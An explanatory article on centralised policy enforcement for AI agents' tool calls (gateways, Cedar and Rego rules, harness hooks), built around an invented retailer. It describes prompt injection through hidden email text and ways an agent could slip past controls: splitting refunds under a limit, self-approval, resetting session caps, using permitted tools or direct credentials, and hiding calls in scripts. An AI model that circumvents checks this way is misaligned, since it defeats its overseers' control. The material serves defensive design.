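# Centralised policy enforcement across many AI agents without modifying agent code: design patterns and trade-offs

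## What it means to enforce one policy on many agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending an email. A tool call is a request to run a tool with given arguments. Centralised policy enforcement means writing an organisation's rules about tool calls in one place and applying them to every agent from outside, so no team has to build them into its own program. The idea comes from access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data, and much of its vocabulary is decades older than language models.

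Fernhill, an invented company, sells camping equipment online and has three AI agents. Its developers use a coding assistant that reads files and runs commands on their laptops. Its customer-service team built an agent that answers emails and issues refunds, using a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made parts. Its sales department bought a third agent, which runs on the vendor's servers and reads Fernhill's customer database to prepare sales emails. Management has two rules: a person must approve any refund above $500, and customer records must not leave the company.

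Both rules apply to all three agents, even where the connection is not obvious. The coding assistant has no refund button, but it can run a script that calls the payment service. It can also paste a few rows of the customer table into a bug report on a public website to show what went wrong.

### Why prompts and scattered code fall short

The quickest way to give an agent a rule is to put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, describes this as the normal arrangement for agents with real tools, in which the model sees the policy and "compliance is delegated to its reasoning". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because a prompt guides the model but does not guarantee compliance.

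A model that must obey a rule in its prompt also reads everything else it is given, which can include prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that steers an agent into following instructions its user did not give. Suppose a customer's email to Fernhill contains a line, in white letters on a white background, stating that Finance has already approved all refunds up to $2,000. The service agent reads that line alongside the rule it contradicts. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, object to relying on prompts because the same fallible reasoner has to interpret untrusted text and enforce its own limits, so a successful injection can also compromise the enforcement.

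Agents also break rules when no attacker is involved. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines a class of failures in which an action looks normal and is what the user wanted, but violates policy because of facts the model never received. For example, Fernhill's sales agent might email a customer list to a colleague who left last week and now works for an outside contractor. Rewording the prompt would not help, because employment status is recorded in the personnel system and changes from day to day.

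Knowing a policy is different from following it, and *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests the two separately. In one set of trials, the agents fetched the current company policy every time but one. A different scenario tests whether an outside guard can stop a refund that comes too early.

Prompts are still useful for rules that nobody can state exactly. *From Alignment to Access Control* gives sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, as a case where only probabilistic methods are available. Its warning applies to rules that have a concrete definition and that a hard mechanism can enforce. A $500 limit is plainly such a rule, but the rule on customer records is less clearly one until someone at Fernhill decides what counts as a customer record.

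The next option is for each team to program the rules into its own agent, which works well enough until the rules change. When Finance lowers the limit to $300, the service team changes a number, but nobody remembers to update the scripts on the laptops, and the vendor adds the request to a queue. Large companies had this problem long before agents. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), a standard for writing access rules, describes enterprises that configured every point of enforcement separately. This made changing the policy "expensive and unreliable", and it was almost impossible to get a consolidated view of the safeguards in force. To find out which of Fernhill's agents obey the refund limit, an auditor would have to read three codebases, including one that Fernhill cannot see.

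### One refund, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between an application called the host, the clients it creates, and the servers that offer tools. Each client connects to exactly one server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) tools specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own. The architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. That is sensible for a single application, but Fernhill has three hosts from three makers, so it would have to put the same rule in three places.

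Suppose a customer writes that a $640 tent arrived torn. The service agent decides on a refund, and its client prepares a request that names the method (tools/call), the tool (say, issue_refund), the order number and the amount. Before the request reaches the payment server, a *policy enforcement point* intercepts it and sends a description of the proposed call to a *policy decision point*, which alone evaluates the rules and returns an answer. In Oathpost, the governance system Shaw (2026) built and tested in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, the description covers the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and a few counts of recent calls.

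The decision point reads the rules that Finance and Legal have put in a *policy store*. It may also need facts that the request does not contain, such as what the customer originally paid or whether anyone has approved the refund. It gets these from a *source of attributes*, which OASIS calls a policy information point. At Fernhill this would be the order database and the list of approvals.

When a refund needs a manager's approval and doesn't have it yet, allowing it would be wrong, but simply denying it would be unhelpful. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for systems that enforce policy on agents' actions, requires five possible decisions: allow, deny, modify the arguments, pause for a person's approval, or defer until more information arrives. Here the enforcement point pauses the refund while a manager reviews it. Millstone and colleagues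 set two conditions for the approval. It must travel on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and it must cover every detail of the request that matters to the policy. Without the second condition, an agent could get approval for a $640 refund and then issue one for $6,400.

Once the manager agrees, the enforcement point forwards the call and the customer gets the money. Oathpost's decision point writes one *audit record* per decision before it answers, and each record contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. Shaw uses the term "evidence gap" for a call without a decision record. Fernhill's auditor can read one log instead of three codebases, as long as every call passed through the system that keeps the log.

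This arrangement scales because a company can add enforcement points without writing another policy. OASIS thought it unrealistic to expect every enforcement point to send requests in the same format, so it defined one standard form to translate them into. Finance writes the $500 rule once, but the translation can introduce mistakes. If the payment service counts in cents and the translator reads them as dollars, managers will have to approve every refund above $5.

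The rule determines how much of a call an enforcement point must read. Since the Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July, HTTP requests carry the method and tool name in their headers, so an intermediary can use those to authorise a call without opening the body. The headers are enough to enforce a rule that the coding assistant may never call issue_refund, but enforcing the $500 limit requires reading the amount in the body.

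The rule on customer records also requires a memory of earlier calls, because reading a record and sending an email are each part of the job, but doing one after the other may leak data. Errico therefore has the system keep a history of each session, and gives a sample rule that blocks an email if the recipient is outside the company's domains and the session has already touched personal data. Even the refund rule needs some memory, or two refunds of $450 on the same order will both pass. The system must also be able to tell which calls belong together. Errico's gateway design, which places an intermediary between agent and tools, does this with a session identifier taken from the requests. The July release of MCP removed the protocol's own session header, and applications that need to carry state between calls now have to pass an explicit handle. SecurityWeek describes the new version as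 shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, and carrying state between calls looks like one of them.

### Where the design comes from

The oldest piece is the reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed it for the US Air Force, where people with different security clearances had to share one computer and any of them might run a hostile program. A reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The study required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

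GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, broke the second requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while the supervisor program worked on the user's behalf. Counting the supervisor itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The system must check that every access to every object is authorised, which they noted requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An MCP request carries the client's name, but the client fills it in. Millstone and colleagues have the platform attach the agent's identity, outside any argument the agent controls, because an agent that could choose its identity could avoid the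 stricter policy meant for it.

The names for these parts, "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point", came later. OASIS took them from RFC 3198, a 2001 document on internet terminology, and matched them to similar terms in a 1996 ISO framework.

Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. That is a warning for a company in Fernhill's position, because putting rules around finished agents is a retrofit. The usual reply is that the rules are not an attempt to repair the agent. Errico treats the model and the software around it as potentially compromised and puts the check where the agent's decisions turn into operations on other systems. Anderson's monitor stood in roughly the same place in relation to a hostile user's program. The reply holds only if the agent has no other route to those systems. A coding assistant with a command line and the payment service's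 password can reach that service without going through the check.

The other warning is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because it has to satisfy every one of them and a mistake in it can harm them all. A central decision point is shared machinery, so a bad rule in Fernhill's policy store soon affects all three agents, not just one as it would in a single agent's code.

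### Fail modes and observe mode

A shared decision point can also fail. If it does not respond, a *fail-closed* enforcement point refuses the call, and Fernhill's refunds stop until someone repairs the service. A *fail-open* one allows the call, and work continues without policy enforcement. Designers disagree about the right default. Errico's core requirements forbid any fail-open mode that bypasses policy, although the same specification describes the choice as configurable for checks that run inside the agent's process. Oathpost fails open with an alert unless the operator changes the setting.

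Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing by default because a mechanism that wrongly refuses access will quickly draw complaints, while one that wrongly permits it may go unnoticed. They were writing about design errors, but the same reasoning applies to outages. Not every call needs the same treatment, though. Fernhill could sensibly fail closed on refunds and fail open on searches of the product manual.

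In *observe mode*, the decision point evaluates the policy and records its answer, but the action goes ahead regardless. In *enforce mode*, the action proceeds only if the answer allows it. Operators use observe mode to test a policy before it can interrupt anyone's work. Fernhill, for example, might discover that its service agent issues forty refunds a day that exceed $500, more than its managers could review. A separate setting controls what happens in an outage, so a role in enforce mode can still fail open, as it does under Oathpost's defaults.

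### What "without modifying agent code" means

Enforcing a policy without modifying an agent's code still requires changing something around the agent, and somebody must have the authority to make that change. Errico sorts designs by what the organisation controls: the network, the code, the host machine, or only the policy. For Fernhill, the options that leave the code alone are as follows.

| What changes | What checks the call | Who must control it | Where Fernhill could use it |
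|---|---|---|---|
| The address of the tool server | A gateway between agent and tools | Whoever sets up the agent's tool connections | Service agent |
| A configuration file | A hook: an outside program that runs before each tool call | Whoever manages the settings of the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls | Coding assistant |
| The network route | An egress proxy on the outgoing path | Network administrators | Coding assistant, service agent |
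| The host machine | A monitor in the operating-system kernel | Administrators of the machine | Coding assistant, service agent |
| The vendor's settings | A hook inside the vendor's service | The vendor; Fernhill controls only the policy | Sales agent |

Code and configuration are harder to separate than the table suggests. Errico's gateway design changes only the address of the tool endpoint, but if that address is hard-coded, someone has to edit the source. A configuration file on a developer's laptop constrains the developer only if they cannot change it back. By a strict reading, adding a wrapper, which is a piece of code placed around a tool function inside the agent's own process, counts as modifying the agent's code. Wrappers may leave the agent's logic unchanged, but Errico recommends them to organisations that control the code and can modify it.

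Changing the address also redirects only the calls that use the new one. If the service agent keeps its password for the payment service, it can still call that service directly. Millstone and colleagues keep the backend credential behind the enforcement point partly for this reason, and Fernhill would also want to block the direct route on its network. So even if no agent code changes, the service team, the payments team and the network administrators may need to coordinate.

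The sales agent is the hardest of the three to govern because Fernhill does not control its network, code or host. Errico's specification calls for vendors to provide a hook that runs before a tool has any effect, waits for the customer's decision and enforces it. The customer has to trust the vendor to call the hook every time. If the vendor offers no hook, Fernhill can put a check in front of its own customer database to refuse or narrow the agent's requests. But Fernhill cannot see what happens to the rows once they reach the vendor's servers, and by then customer records have arguably left the company.

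## Documented designs: gateways between agents and tools

A gateway is a server that agents connect to instead of directly to their tools. In *Agent gateway*, Hayes and Downie (2026) distinguish it from an API gateway, which routes requests from applications to back-end services, and an AI gateway, which manages calls to language models. An agent gateway also controls which tools an agent can start and which data it can reach.

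### One session through a gateway

A gateway appears to its clients as a single MCP server, although it may have many servers behind it. If Fernhill puts its payment, order and email servers behind one gateway, two of them might offer a tool named "search". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the proxy add a server identifier to each tool's name. It warns against using a server's self-declared name as this identifier, because two servers can declare the same name.

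The client usually begins by asking for the list of tools. The gateway reads the caller's credentials and returns only the tools this caller may use, so issue_refund appears in the service agent's list but not the coding assistant's. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a separate request with the tool's name and arguments. The gateway verifies the caller's token. Then, as the enforcement point, it gets a decision from the policy engine, forwards or refuses the call, and logs the outcome. It can also inspect a result before the agent receives it.

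MCP gained headers in July that made much of this easier. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that, before then, a gateway had to parse the body of a request just to distinguish calling a tool from listing the available tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source body for agent infrastructure, found that in most cases companies never wrote rules that depended on such parsing, and their MCP traffic went ungoverned.

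A server can also mark individual arguments for the client to copy into headers, provided they are whole numbers, text or true-or-false values. If Fernhill's payment server counted refunds in whole dollars and marked the amount, an ordinary web proxy could enforce the $500 limit without reading the body. But because the client makes the copy, something further along has to confirm that the header matches the body. Customers' email addresses should stay out of headers, because every intermediary on the path can read them.

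The wording of a refusal can affect what the model tries next. MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, which clients should show to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A message that a refund exceeds $500 can help a model fix a mistyped amount, but it could also lead the model to avoid the limit by splitting an $800 refund into two of $400.

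### Why hiding a tool is not enough

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* claims that filtering the tool list to leave out tools that policy would always deny removes "an entire class of risk", because a model can't attempt to call a tool it has no information about.

A client can call a tool without first requesting the list of tools, so hiding a tool from the list doesn't guarantee that an agent won't try to call it. In the tests in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the reader types two refund calls at a command line without listing the tools first, and the gateway evaluates both. A model could learn a hidden tool's name from an old conversation or a code repository, or an attacker could put the name in an email.

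Tool lists can also become outdated. A server can set how long a list remains valid, such as five minutes in the MCP specification's example. Until that time expires, an agent may keep using a list that includes a tool Finance has just switched off.

The more basic limitation is that a list of tools can't express conditions. Amazon's gateway uses partial evaluation to decide which tools to leave out. It runs the policies before the arguments are known and omits the tools for which every possible call would fail. The refund tool has to stay on the list because the service agent may issue small refunds, so only a check on the call itself can stop a refund of $800.

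Filtering the tool list is still worthwhile because a shorter list gives the model fewer chances to choose the wrong tool, but filtering alone can't enforce the policy.

### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a hosted version of this design as the policy feature of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The feature has been generally available since 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes it as a way for security and compliance teams to define rules "without modifying agent code".

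An administrator stores policies in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. In enforcing mode, the gateway then refuses every tool call that no policy permits. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can read the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway and the arguments of the call.

Some of these facts are more trustworthy than others. A claim in the caller's login token, such as a job role, comes from the identity system, and the model can't change it. The tool call's arguments come from the model, but a policy can still rely on a refund amount because the payment server will refund the same amount the policy checked. The policy may not be able to rely on a date. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it takes that date from the tool call. If the model supplied the wrong date, a late refund could go through unless the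 refund tool looked up the order itself.

A policy that names a particular tool must also name a particular gateway, so it can't be written once and shared across gateways. If Fernhill ran one gateway for customer service and another for its developers, it would need a copy of the refund rule for each, and Finance would have to remember to update both when it changed the limit.

AgentCore fails closed in at least one common situation. According to AWS, a gateway that lacks permission to consult its policy engine denies all tool calls, even those its policies permit. The permission is easy to miss because attaching an engine to an existing gateway doesn't update the gateway's permissions automatically, according to Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*. A missing permission would stop Fernhill's refunds, but somebody would notice within the hour.

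AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an administrator can set either a single policy or a whole engine to observe mode, which is called LOG_ONLY in both cases. Before lowering the refund limit to $300, Fernhill could add the stricter rule in LOG_ONLY and watch a counter of the requests whose outcome it would have changed. Setting the whole engine to LOG_ONLY for this test would be a bad idea because it would also suspend every other rule on the gateway.

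### The refund rule in Cedar

AgentCore's policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It names a caller (the principal), an action and a resource, and it can add conditions. If Fernhill's refund tool takes whole dollars, the rule for refunds that need no approval looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
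  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The engine follows the procedure in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. It denies a request if any forbid policy matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit policy matches and denies it if none does.

For a $300 refund, the condition is true, so the permit matches. There is no forbid, so the gateway forwards the call. For an $800 refund, the condition is false and nothing matches, so the gateway refuses it.

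This works only as long as nobody else permits refunds. Suppose another team, in a hurry to get its tools working, adds a policy that permits every action on the gateway. AWS's own examples include one like that, as a baseline for narrower prohibitions. It matches the $800 refund, and the money goes out. Fernhill can protect itself with a prohibition:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
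  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  context.input.amount > 500
};
```

| Policies on the gateway | $300 refund | $800 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Permit refunds up to $500 | Allow | Deny: nothing permits it |
| The same, plus a permit for every action | Allow | Allow |
| Both of those, plus the forbid above $500 | Allow | Deny: the forbid wins |

*Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but writes the condition as amount < 500, which denies a refund of exactly $500. The syntax of the comparison also depends on the amount's declared type. AgentCore turns a JSON integer into a whole number but turns the more general "number" type into a decimal, which Cedar compares with a method such as lessThanOrEqual instead of the usual symbols.

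Because Cedar has no loops or stored state, a program can analyse its policies mathematically. AWS's analysis tool translates the policies into formulas and looks for ones that allow everything, can never apply, or cancel each other out. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule seems reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund the first was meant to allow.

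The tool can also compare two versions of a policy set, and it would report that the other team's broad permit had made refunds more permissive. But it can't check rules against what Finance intended, so a person has to notice that Amount < 500, though consistent, is the wrong rule.

### Code before and after the call

Cedar can't look up data, so if a rule depends on what the customer originally paid, something else has to fetch that figure and pass it to the policy. AgentCore does this with interceptors, which are functions the gateway runs before it calls a tool or before it returns the result.

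HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026), a repost of an AWS walkthrough, combines the two mechanisms for an insurance company that wants to let users in the EU see summaries of claims but not open individual ones. A request interceptor looks up the user's location and adds it to the arguments of the call. Cedar then evaluates the request and forbids the tools for individual claims if the location is in the EU. At Fernhill, an interceptor could add the original price in the same way, and Cedar could forbid refunds that exceed it.

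The order matters because Cedar evaluates the request after the interceptor has rewritten it, so a bug in the interceptor can cause a wrong policy decision. For example, AWS's demonstration code assigns the location "UNKNOWN" to any user missing from its table, and a forbid rule that tests only for "EU" would let that user through.

An interceptor is also ordinary code that developers have to maintain. According to AWS, Cedar adds less than a millisecond to a call, logs each decision automatically, and accepts new rules without redeployment. An interceptor has to start up and run, its developers must add their own logging, and it must be redeployed after every change. Rules in interceptors are still centralised, but they're harder to audit than rules in Cedar, and a company that puts most of its policy in interceptors partly recreates the scattered code it wanted to avoid.

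A response interceptor can remove personal data from a tool's result, but it doesn't process everything the tool sends. AWS's *Types of interceptors* explains that when a tool streams its response, the gateway forwards progress updates and log messages to the client without passing them through the interceptor. If the order server wrote a customer's address into a progress message, the address would reach the client unredacted.

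Fernhill's rule on customer records is also hard to enforce because the policy must recognise a customer record in the body of an email. AgentCore lets a policy consult a guardrail, a separate classifier that looks for things like account numbers and returns a result or a confidence score, and refuse the call if the classifier finds anything. AWS calls its enforcement deterministic, which is true of the policy's final check of the classifier's output, but the classifier itself can miss a customer list that the agent has paraphrased. An administrator who lowers the confidence threshold to catch more will also block more legitimate email.

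### Holding a refund for approval

Cedar has no answer between allow and deny, so the gateway needs some other mechanism to hold an $800 refund until a manager decides.

In MCP, a server can reply to a call with "input_required" and a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company quoted by Model Context Protocol, plans to use this to confirm deletions with the user. This works for a coding assistant with a person present, but it suits Fernhill's email agent badly, because nobody is at the client to answer and the answer would arrive through the same client that requested the refund.

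AWS added a different mechanism this summer. Dogwood is an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that the policy permits only if a matching approval, for the same stock and number of shares, occurred within the past hour. For an $800 refund, the sequence would run as follows:

1. The agent requests the refund, and the gateway denies it because the session contains no approval.
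2. The agent calls an approval tool, which contacts a manager and waits.
3. The manager agrees, the tool returns "approved", and the policy engine records the result.
4. The agent requests the refund again. The policy finds the approval and allows the call.

In this design, the gateway refuses a request instead of holding it, and the agent has to know to ask for approval and try again. Somebody must explain this in the tool's description or the agent's prompt, so the agent needs some new instructions even if its code stays the same.

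The security of this arrangement depends on whether the policy checks the approval call's input or its output. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another repost from AWS, describes a private bank whose agent needs an adviser's approval for trades over $25,000. The article's sample policy checks for an approval call whose input has the status "approved". The caller writes that input, so an agent that can call the approval tool can approve its own trade. The share-sale example avoids this by checking the tool's output, which the agent doesn't control.

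A second gap in the bank's policy is that it doesn't check whether the trade being made matches the approved one, the mismatch that Millstone and colleagues warn against. It does limit each approval to a single use. The share-sale policy compares the trade details but would accept the same approval repeatedly within the hour. Fernhill needs both protections, so it would have to combine the two examples.

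The manager probably can't simply call the approval tool directly. AgentCore identifies a session by combining an ID with the end user's identity, so if she logged in under her own name, her approval wouldn't be in the history that the agent's refund policy checks. The approval tool therefore has to contact her.

The caller supplies the session ID, so an agent can start a new session with an empty history. An approval rule still works, since it finds no approval and refuses the call, but a spending cap can be exceeded because the running total resets to zero. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a determined caller. At Fernhill, the cap can fail even without a determined caller. If each customer email opens a new session, a customer who writes twice about the same order can get $450 each time.

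Timing can let transfers exceed a cap even within one session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the policy add up requests instead, so it denies the third.

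Memory has other drawbacks. Rules about history can look back at most 24 hours, so a refund approved on Friday afternoon won't go through on Monday. Adding or changing such a rule ends all open sessions and discards any approvals waiting in them. Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't cover these conditions either. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

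An interceptor could do the whole job in code. It can answer a call immediately without contacting the tool, so it could open a ticket for the manager and tell the agent that the refund is pending. This is closer to a real hold, but Fernhill would have to write and maintain the interceptor.

### Other gateways and other languages

AgentCore's competitors differ in where they run and in how people write their rules. Besides Cedar, the two languages a buyer is most likely to meet are CEL and Rego. CEL, the Common Expression Language, came from Google. A CEL rule is a single expression, such as `tool == "issue_refund" && amount <= 500`, which the gateway evaluates as true or false. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and it can return any value its author likes. The refund rule can therefore have three outcomes:

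```
package refunds

default decision := "deny"
decision := "allow" if input.amount <= 500
decision := "hold" if input.amount > 500
```

The Rego policy returns "allow" for a $300 refund and "hold" for an $800 one. Rego expresses Fernhill's rule more directly than Cedar does, but "hold" has no effect unless the enforcement point can pause a call and find a manager. Rego's flexibility also makes it harder to analyse mathematically.

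agentgateway is an open-source proxy that organisations run on their own servers, with rules in CEL. Like AgentCore's gateway, it can put several MCP servers behind one address. agentgateway's *MCP spec compatibility* describes how it translates between versions of the protocol, which would let Fernhill keep an old payment server while its agents move to the new release. Its default order of operations differs from Amazon's. agentgateway runs authorisation before external processing, the step that hands a request to outside code. If that code changes the request, authorisation has judged a version that the tool never receives. An operator can configure external processing to run earlier.

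IBM's ContextForge is another open-source gateway that organisations run themselves. Its plug-ins can check a tool's arguments before the call and the result afterwards, and one plug-in passes the decision to Open Policy Agent.

InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a broader architecture, with nine governance domains and four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. Two Microsoft products enforce rules on tool calls in different places. The Agent 365 tooling gateway runs in Microsoft's cloud, between agents and the tool servers that administrators have approved. The Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source library that mostly runs inside the agent's own process, so it's closer to a wrapper than to a gateway.

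| Design | Where it runs | How people write rules | What the rules can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | AWS's cloud | Cedar, or Dogwood for rules about history | Caller, tool and arguments; results through an interceptor |
| agentgateway | The organisation's servers | CEL | Caller's token and tool name; more through external processing |
| ContextForge | The organisation's servers | Plug-ins, including one for Rego | Arguments before the call, results after it |
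| Agent 365 tooling gateway | Microsoft's cloud | Administrators' settings | Calls to the tool servers it manages |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Mostly the agent's process | YAML, Rego or Cedar | The proposed action and its arguments |

A policy written for one gateway may not work in another, even if both use Cedar. agentic-community's *Policy Enforcement* documents an open-source gateway that also uses Cedar and denies by default. But it derives actions from web addresses (a POST request to a memory address becomes "memory:store_memory") and takes the caller's identity from request headers. AgentCore derives actions from MCP tools and identity from a login token or an AWS role. Fernhill's refund rule would be valid Cedar in both, but it would match nothing in the open-source gateway until someone rewrote it.

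### Can a model get around the gateway?

AWS describes AgentCore's policy layer as "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent". The private-bank walkthrough states that temporal policies can't be bypassed whatever the agent does. Both documents note that the policies apply only to traffic routed through the gateway.

Within that traffic, the claim largely holds. A prompt injection may change the service agent's behaviour, but Cedar only compares 800 with 500. The claim also depends on the gateway being set up properly. AWS's getting-started tutorial turns off caller authentication for simplicity, and a gateway left that way in production couldn't distinguish the service agent from any other caller that had the gateway's address.

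A model whose calls all go through the gateway can also reach a forbidden result through a permitted tool. The insurance company's server offers five tools, including text_to_sql, which turns a question into a database query. As AWS describes it, the rule for EU users covers the two tools that open individual claims and doesn't mention text_to_sql, so an EU user could ask for the same claims in a query. The gateway's location policy wouldn't block that query, so the database, which restricts rows and columns by the user's role, would have to. In general, the more a tool can do with a free-form argument, the less useful it is for a gateway to inspect the call.

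HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Extending MCP support for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, also reposted from AWS, describes controls on who may invoke a gateway, such as limiting it to callers inside a private network. Those controls keep out unauthorised callers, but they don't stop an agent from bypassing the gateway.

Fernhill could close that gap for its service agent by withholding the payment password and blocking the direct network route. The sales agent will use the gateway only if its vendor lets customers choose the address of the tool server. The coding assistant is harder to cover because it reads files and runs commands with tools built into its own harness, which don't produce MCP requests for a gateway to examine. If it pasted customer records into a public bug report, the gateway would have no record of it.

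## Documented designs: wrappers, hooks, network proxies and kernel monitors

A check on the coding assistant's built-in tools has to run in the agent's process, its harness, the network path or the operating system, rather than in a gateway. Errico's AARM specification, published in February 2026, describes four architectures: a gateway, SDK instrumentation (wrappers and similar code inside the agent's process), a kernel monitor, and vendor integration for agents that run on somebody else's servers. Errico sets requirements and leaves implementation to others, so the specification's ratings of how hard each design is to bypass are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements.

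### Wrappers and framework callbacks

In Python, a wrapper that runs Fernhill's refund tool only if policy allows the call might look like this:

```
def guarded(tool):
    def call(**arguments):
        if ask_policy(tool.__name__, arguments) != "allow":
            return "Refused by company policy"
        return tool(**arguments)
    return call

issue_refund = guarded(issue_refund)
```

Many agent frameworks can run the same check in a callback, a function that the framework calls whenever a tool is about to start. An example in Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation uses a callback to block any change to a file called .env, where developers often keep passwords.

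The main advantage of working inside the process is access to context. A wrapper can read the customer's original email, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, the model's reasoning. It could therefore detect that the customer asked for a replacement tent but the agent is about to issue a refund. A gateway would receive only an ordinary $300 refund request, unless someone had set up the host to send the email too.

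But a wrapper checks only the calls that go through it. It misses tools that somebody adds later and forgets to wrap, and native code that the program calls directly. If the service agent can run Python it writes itself, that Python can import the payment library and bypass the wrapped function.

How a wrapper fails depends on small coding decisions. In the example above, if ask_policy can't reach the decision point and raises an error, the refund doesn't happen. A developer who catches the error to keep the agent from crashing may turn a fail-closed check into a fail-open one without noticing. Anthropic says its SDK fails closed on timeouts, blocking the tool call if a callback exceeds its time limit.

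Adding a wrapper to the service agent's source modifies its code, and so does passing a callback to the SDK. If the payments team publishes issue_refund as a library that every agent imports, that team can put the wrapper in the library, and the service agent gets the check with its next update, without anyone editing the agent. But if the service team can go back to an old version of the library, the refund rule applies only as long as that team agrees to it.

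### Hooks in coding agents

Wrapping is less practical for a coding agent that Fernhill bought, because its tools are part of the product. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, offer hooks instead. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to test refunds, and the model proposes the command `python refund.py --order 4471 --amount 640`. The exchange goes like this:

1. Before running the command, the harness raises an event called PreToolUse and looks for hooks that match the tool's name, in this case Bash.
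2. The harness starts the hook and sends it a description of the call in JSON, including the tool's name, the full command and the working directory.
3. The hook reaches a verdict, either alone or by asking Fernhill's policy decision point.
4. To refuse, the hook exits with code 2 and an explanation, or exits with code 0 and prints a JSON decision of "deny". If it exits with 0 and prints nothing, it has no objection, and the harness continues with its ordinary permission checks.
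5. After a refusal, the harness cancels the command and shows the model the explanation.

Claude Code can also send the description straight to a web address. Fernhill could then run a single policy service for all its laptops, with no script to maintain on each.

By default, Claude Code runs a command even if the hook checking it malfunctions. Unix programs usually report failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code treats that as an error in the hook and doesn't block the command. A web hook's refusal has to be sent in a successful HTTP response, so if Fernhill's policy service answers with the standard "403 Forbidden", the command runs. A mistyped path, a crash or a timeout also lets the command run.

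From version 2.1.295, administrators can set `onFailure` to "block", which makes all of these failures stop the call. A hook that enforces company policy should probably use this setting, although an outage of the policy service would then stop every matching tool call on every laptop.

A hook also receives only the text of a command. If the assistant has already written the refund request into fix.py, the hook receives `python fix.py`, which looks harmless. The hook could have inspected fix.py when the assistant wrote it, but it would have had to detect a refund request in arbitrary code.

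OpenAI's *Hooks* describes nearly the same exchange for Codex. The *Codex CLI Adapter*, which converts Codex's hook messages to a common format, lists only small differences from Claude Code's, such as extra fields and another name for the file-editing tool. But in Claude Code, a hook can return "ask" to pass the decision to the developer. As of May 2026, Codex didn't support that answer, so it marked the hook as failed and ran the command. A script that holds large refunds for approval in Claude Code would let them through in Codex.

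OpenAI calls the hook in Codex "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work with another tool. In May, the hook intercepted simple shell commands, file edits and MCP calls, but only some commands that went through a newer shell mechanism, and no web searches.

### Locking hooks across a fleet

Companies can stop developers from removing a hook by putting it in managed settings, which override the developer's own settings. Anthropic's *Managed settings* lists four ways to deliver them: from a server, through a device-management policy, in a file in a system directory, or in a part of the Windows registry that users can edit. Server delivery needs no access to developers' laptops. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, an organisation's owner edits the policy in a web console, and Claude Code fetches it when a developer signs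 in.

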